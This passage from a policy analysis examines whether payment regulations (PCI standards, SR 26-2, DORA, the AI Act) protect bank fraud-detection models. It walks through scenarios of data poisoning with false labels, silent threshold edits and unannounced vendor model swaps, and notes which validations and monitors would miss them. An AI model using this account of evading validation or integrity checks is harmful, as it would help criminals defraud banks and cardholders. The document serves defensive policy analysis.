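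The Council has separate standards for software vendors: the Secure Software Standard covers the payment software they sell, and a companion standard covers how they develop it, including change management and the integrity of updates. *What to Know About Updates to the PCI Secure Software Standard* (Smith, 2021) describes a module added in April 2021 for software that runs on terminals. A fraud model that a bank builds for its own use generally falls outside both standards.

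The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* are more directly relevant. They name data poisoning as a threat and recommend protecting AI systems in payments against attacks aimed at fraudulent payments. They also recommend that operators validate a system before and throughout its use, consider where the model and its training data came from, and be able to switch it off easily. These recommendations are "guidance only". The one "must" in the list restates the existing obligation for AI systems to meet any applicable PCI standards.

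The principles also recommend that no company fully automate the creation and deployment of software by AI. A bank that retrains its model every night might find it impractical to have a person approve each release. For security patches, the Council accepts anything from a blanket approval to a separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. A bank could probably justify a standing approval for small model updates in the same way.

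The Council also suggests giving AI systems payment tokens (substitute card numbers) or single-use card numbers instead of ordinary ones, to limit the systems' scope and impact. This protects the cards if someone breaks in. But a scoring server that receives only tokens, on a well-separated network, may no longer fall under PCI DSS, and then the standard's change control no longer applies to the model.

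### American guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk from 2011, on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued the same text as SR 26-2. Many articles still cite SR 11-7.

Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means that people with enough expertise, independence and standing should examine a model critically and be able to get it changed. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. If a bank must urgently use a model before validation is complete, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

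The guidance is not enforceable. The regulators state that they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators' guidance on model risk doesn't count fixed rules, such as a floor limit or a hand-written blocking rule, as models. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new. Boosted trees are clearly covered. Models that learn from billions of payments by predicting the next one are harder to classify, because Mastercard calls its own "generative AI" even though a bank would use only the resulting score. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would soon ask the industry for information about banks' use of AI. Until the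 regulators clarify such questions, banks have to decide for themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) makes this complaint about AI in general.

The guidance discusses weak data, wrong assumptions and misuse of models, but not deliberate attacks on them.

### European law

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the most important EU law for an issuer's fraud model. It requires banks and payment companies to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their computer systems, including changes to software and "security parameters". They must also protect the integrity of their data, and they remain fully responsible for anything they outsource. An older EU regulation, from 2018, requires them to monitor payments for fraud, considering at least the amount, stolen credentials and known fraud patterns. It doesn't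 specify how much fraud the monitoring has to catch.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products, including payment terminals. It doesn't cover a fraud model that a bank runs on its own servers, but it probably covers fraud-detection software that a vendor sells to banks for installation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, new products must protect their programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and manufacturers must distribute security updates safely, normally for at least five years. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical help for manufacturers.

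The EU's AI Act does not class fraud detection for card payments as high-risk, although Pyralink's *EU AI Act High-Risk AI* counts fraud detection among the law's high-risk financial uses. Annex III of the law, reproduced in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and makes an exception for "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Even without the exception, a card fraud model would normally fall outside this entry, because it judges whether a payment is genuine, not whether a customer will repay a loan.

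The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the exception to systems whose main intended use is fraud detection. Such a system stays outside the entry even if a bank later uses its output to assess someone's credit. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

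The same draft may explain some of the confusion, because it classes certain other fraud detectors as high-risk, such as a system that flags suspicious claims for public benefits. The entry on life and health insurance also has no exception for fraud detection.

The rules are less clear-cut for a model with two purposes. Revolut uses PRAGMA for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and the credit scoring would presumably be high-risk. Under the draft, the compliance check would then cover only the credit scoring, so Revolut would not have to show that the fraud scores met the same requirements. The two uses share parameters, so protecting one would probably protect the other to some extent.

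The classification matters because Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers almost exactly the attacks on fraud models. It requires high-risk systems to have measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

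A bank that wants to consider these attacks anyway can use the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that NIST, the American standards agency, revised in 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, such as control over training data, labels or source code. The taxonomy is voluntary and probably most useful for giving banks and vendors common terms for test plans and contracts. It has no obvious category for someone who only changes a threshold.

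### A poisoned model with a valid signature

The bank in the earlier investigation installed a model that had learned from 160 false labels. A PCI DSS assessment would have found nothing wrong, because the right people had approved the release and every server had the approved file.

The American guidance is stronger, at least on paper. Under it, testing a model includes critically examining the quality of its data, and validators should compare the model's decisions with later fraud reports. An independent validator who did this for each kind of shop might well have found the problem. But the guidance doesn't specify tests by segment, and a validator who checked only the bank's total losses would almost certainly have missed 19 extra frauds in a week.

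Whether the bank broke a rule under DORA depends on how the labels became false. If an intruder edited them in the database, the bank had failed to protect its data, and its security staff would have to act. If the labels were false because nobody had yet reported the thieves' payments, they accurately recorded what the bank knew, and the bank probably broke no rule, provided it had tested the new model properly.

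The supervisor might never learn of the case. DORA requires banks to report major incidents, and one criterion for these is a loss of more than €100,000. At about €7,100 a week, the losses would take 15 weeks to exceed this threshold, and the incident would also have to meet other criteria.

So the model's owner and its validators must act, and they have a lot of discretion. No binding rule requires the bank to wait for fraud reports before it treats payments as legitimate, to test for triggers, or to keep a list of the payments used to build each model. Without that list, the bank would have struggled to trace the 160 labels.

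### A threshold changed in the settings

Suppose an employee raises the threshold by editing one row in a settings table, and 200 more frauds per million payments get through, as in the earlier example.

Existing rules cover this case fairly well. A fraud threshold is plausibly one of DORA's security parameters and is in any case part of the system, so a change to it must be recorded, tested and approved. DORA's detailed rules also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or make it. PCI DSS requires approval too if the server is within its scope. An unapproved change therefore breaks the rules whether or not the employee meant harm.

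Detecting the change to the threshold is harder. PCI DSS gives configuration and parameter files as examples of critical files, but a database row isn't a file, and an ordinary monitoring tool won't detect a change to it. American validators could also miss the change if they tested only the scores, which would stay the same. Under the guidance, comparing a score with a threshold is a fixed rule and isn't a model on its own. The guidance does warn that a sound model can be risky if misapplied, and a sensible validator would take that to include the threshold.

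Some companies adjust such settings all the time. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*, the acquirer Elavon describes adaptive scoring and dynamic rules in its fraud system. If a program changes the rules every few minutes, nobody can approve each change, so the approval has to cover the program and the limits on what it may do.

The acquirer is responsible for the floor limits on terminals. The PCI PTS POI standard requires terminals to authenticate updates, but this does not stop an intruder who has taken over an operator's account in the terminal-management system, because the intruder sends the new limit through the authorised route.

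None of the rules sets a minimum recall, so the bank's management could openly approve the same threshold to reduce complaints about false alarms and still comply.

### A model on a vendor's servers

A bank is still responsible for a model that a vendor hosts. Under DORA, the contract has to describe the service and the vendor's duty to help after an incident. For critical or important functions, it must also give the bank and its supervisor rights of access and audit. PCI DSS requires the bank to have a written agreement with the vendor about card data and to check at least once a year that the vendor complies with the standard. The American guidance recommends that banks understand a vendor's model, validate it and monitor its results, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

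The bank can monitor outcomes because it learns which payments were fraudulent, but this is slow to reveal a small targeted change. The bank could detect such a change sooner if it knew when the vendor had replaced the model, but none of these rules requires the vendor to report every new version or supply the model's hash.

A bank can ask for contract terms such as a version number with every score, notice before each release, test results by segment, and an attestation that identifies the running model. A small software company might agree to all of them, but an issuer has much less leverage over Visa or Mastercard. A right to audit also doesn't help much if hundreds of banks depend on the same service and none has the staff to examine it. EU supervisors can directly oversee technology providers they designate as critical, which seems better for shared models than hundreds of separate audits.

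### Whether fraud models need rules of their own

The argument for more specific rules is that a bank can comply with the general ones without protecting its model. For example, it can monitor files but leave out the one that contains the fraud model, or validate scores but ignore the threshold. General duties also do little if companies don't apply them to AI. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Central Bank found only a few examples of firms effectively adapting their data management to AI models. This is a weakness because poisoning would have to be stopped in data management.

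Lawmakers can write such a duty in a few lines, as they did in Article 15 of the AI Act. From December 2027, a bank will have to protect its credit-scoring model against poisoning. It is a little odd that the bank will have no equivalent duty for its fraud model, which criminals have a more direct reason to attack. Exempting fraud models from high-risk status still makes sense, because that status brings a lot of paperwork designed to protect people from unfair loan decisions and would slow down updates that banks need quickly.

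The case for relying on existing rules is that change control, independent validation and data integrity requirements already cover most of the attacks in principle. Banks also have a strong incentive to protect their models, since in the EU they normally have to refund customers for unauthorised payments, and there is no confirmed case of criminals poisoning a working payment fraud model. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that the European Banking Authority found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking and payments law, and no immediate need for new guidelines. According to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*, a European Parliament resolution likewise emphasised avoiding unnecessary burdens. However, the lack of significant contradictions between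 the rules doesn't show that they protect fraud models.

The incentive argument is also weaker than it looks. A bank pays for the frauds it misses, but when a manipulated model declines honest customers' cards, much of the harm falls on those customers, and refunds don't help them.

A better argument against specific rules is that they could require the wrong methods. If a regulator had required Neural Cleanse, banks would now be running a test that gives the same result for every model with two classes. Detailed rules about data filters would have a similar problem, because careful attackers get past filters that stop careless ones.

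This suggests a few narrow clarifications to existing rules rather than a new set of rules. Regulators and the PCI Council could state that change control covers the whole model package, including thresholds and exemption lists wherever the bank stores them. They could also require a record of the data used to build each model and require vendors to tell banks when a model changes. These requirements would apply to any detection method, and a bank with a well-designed update pipeline would already have most of the records.
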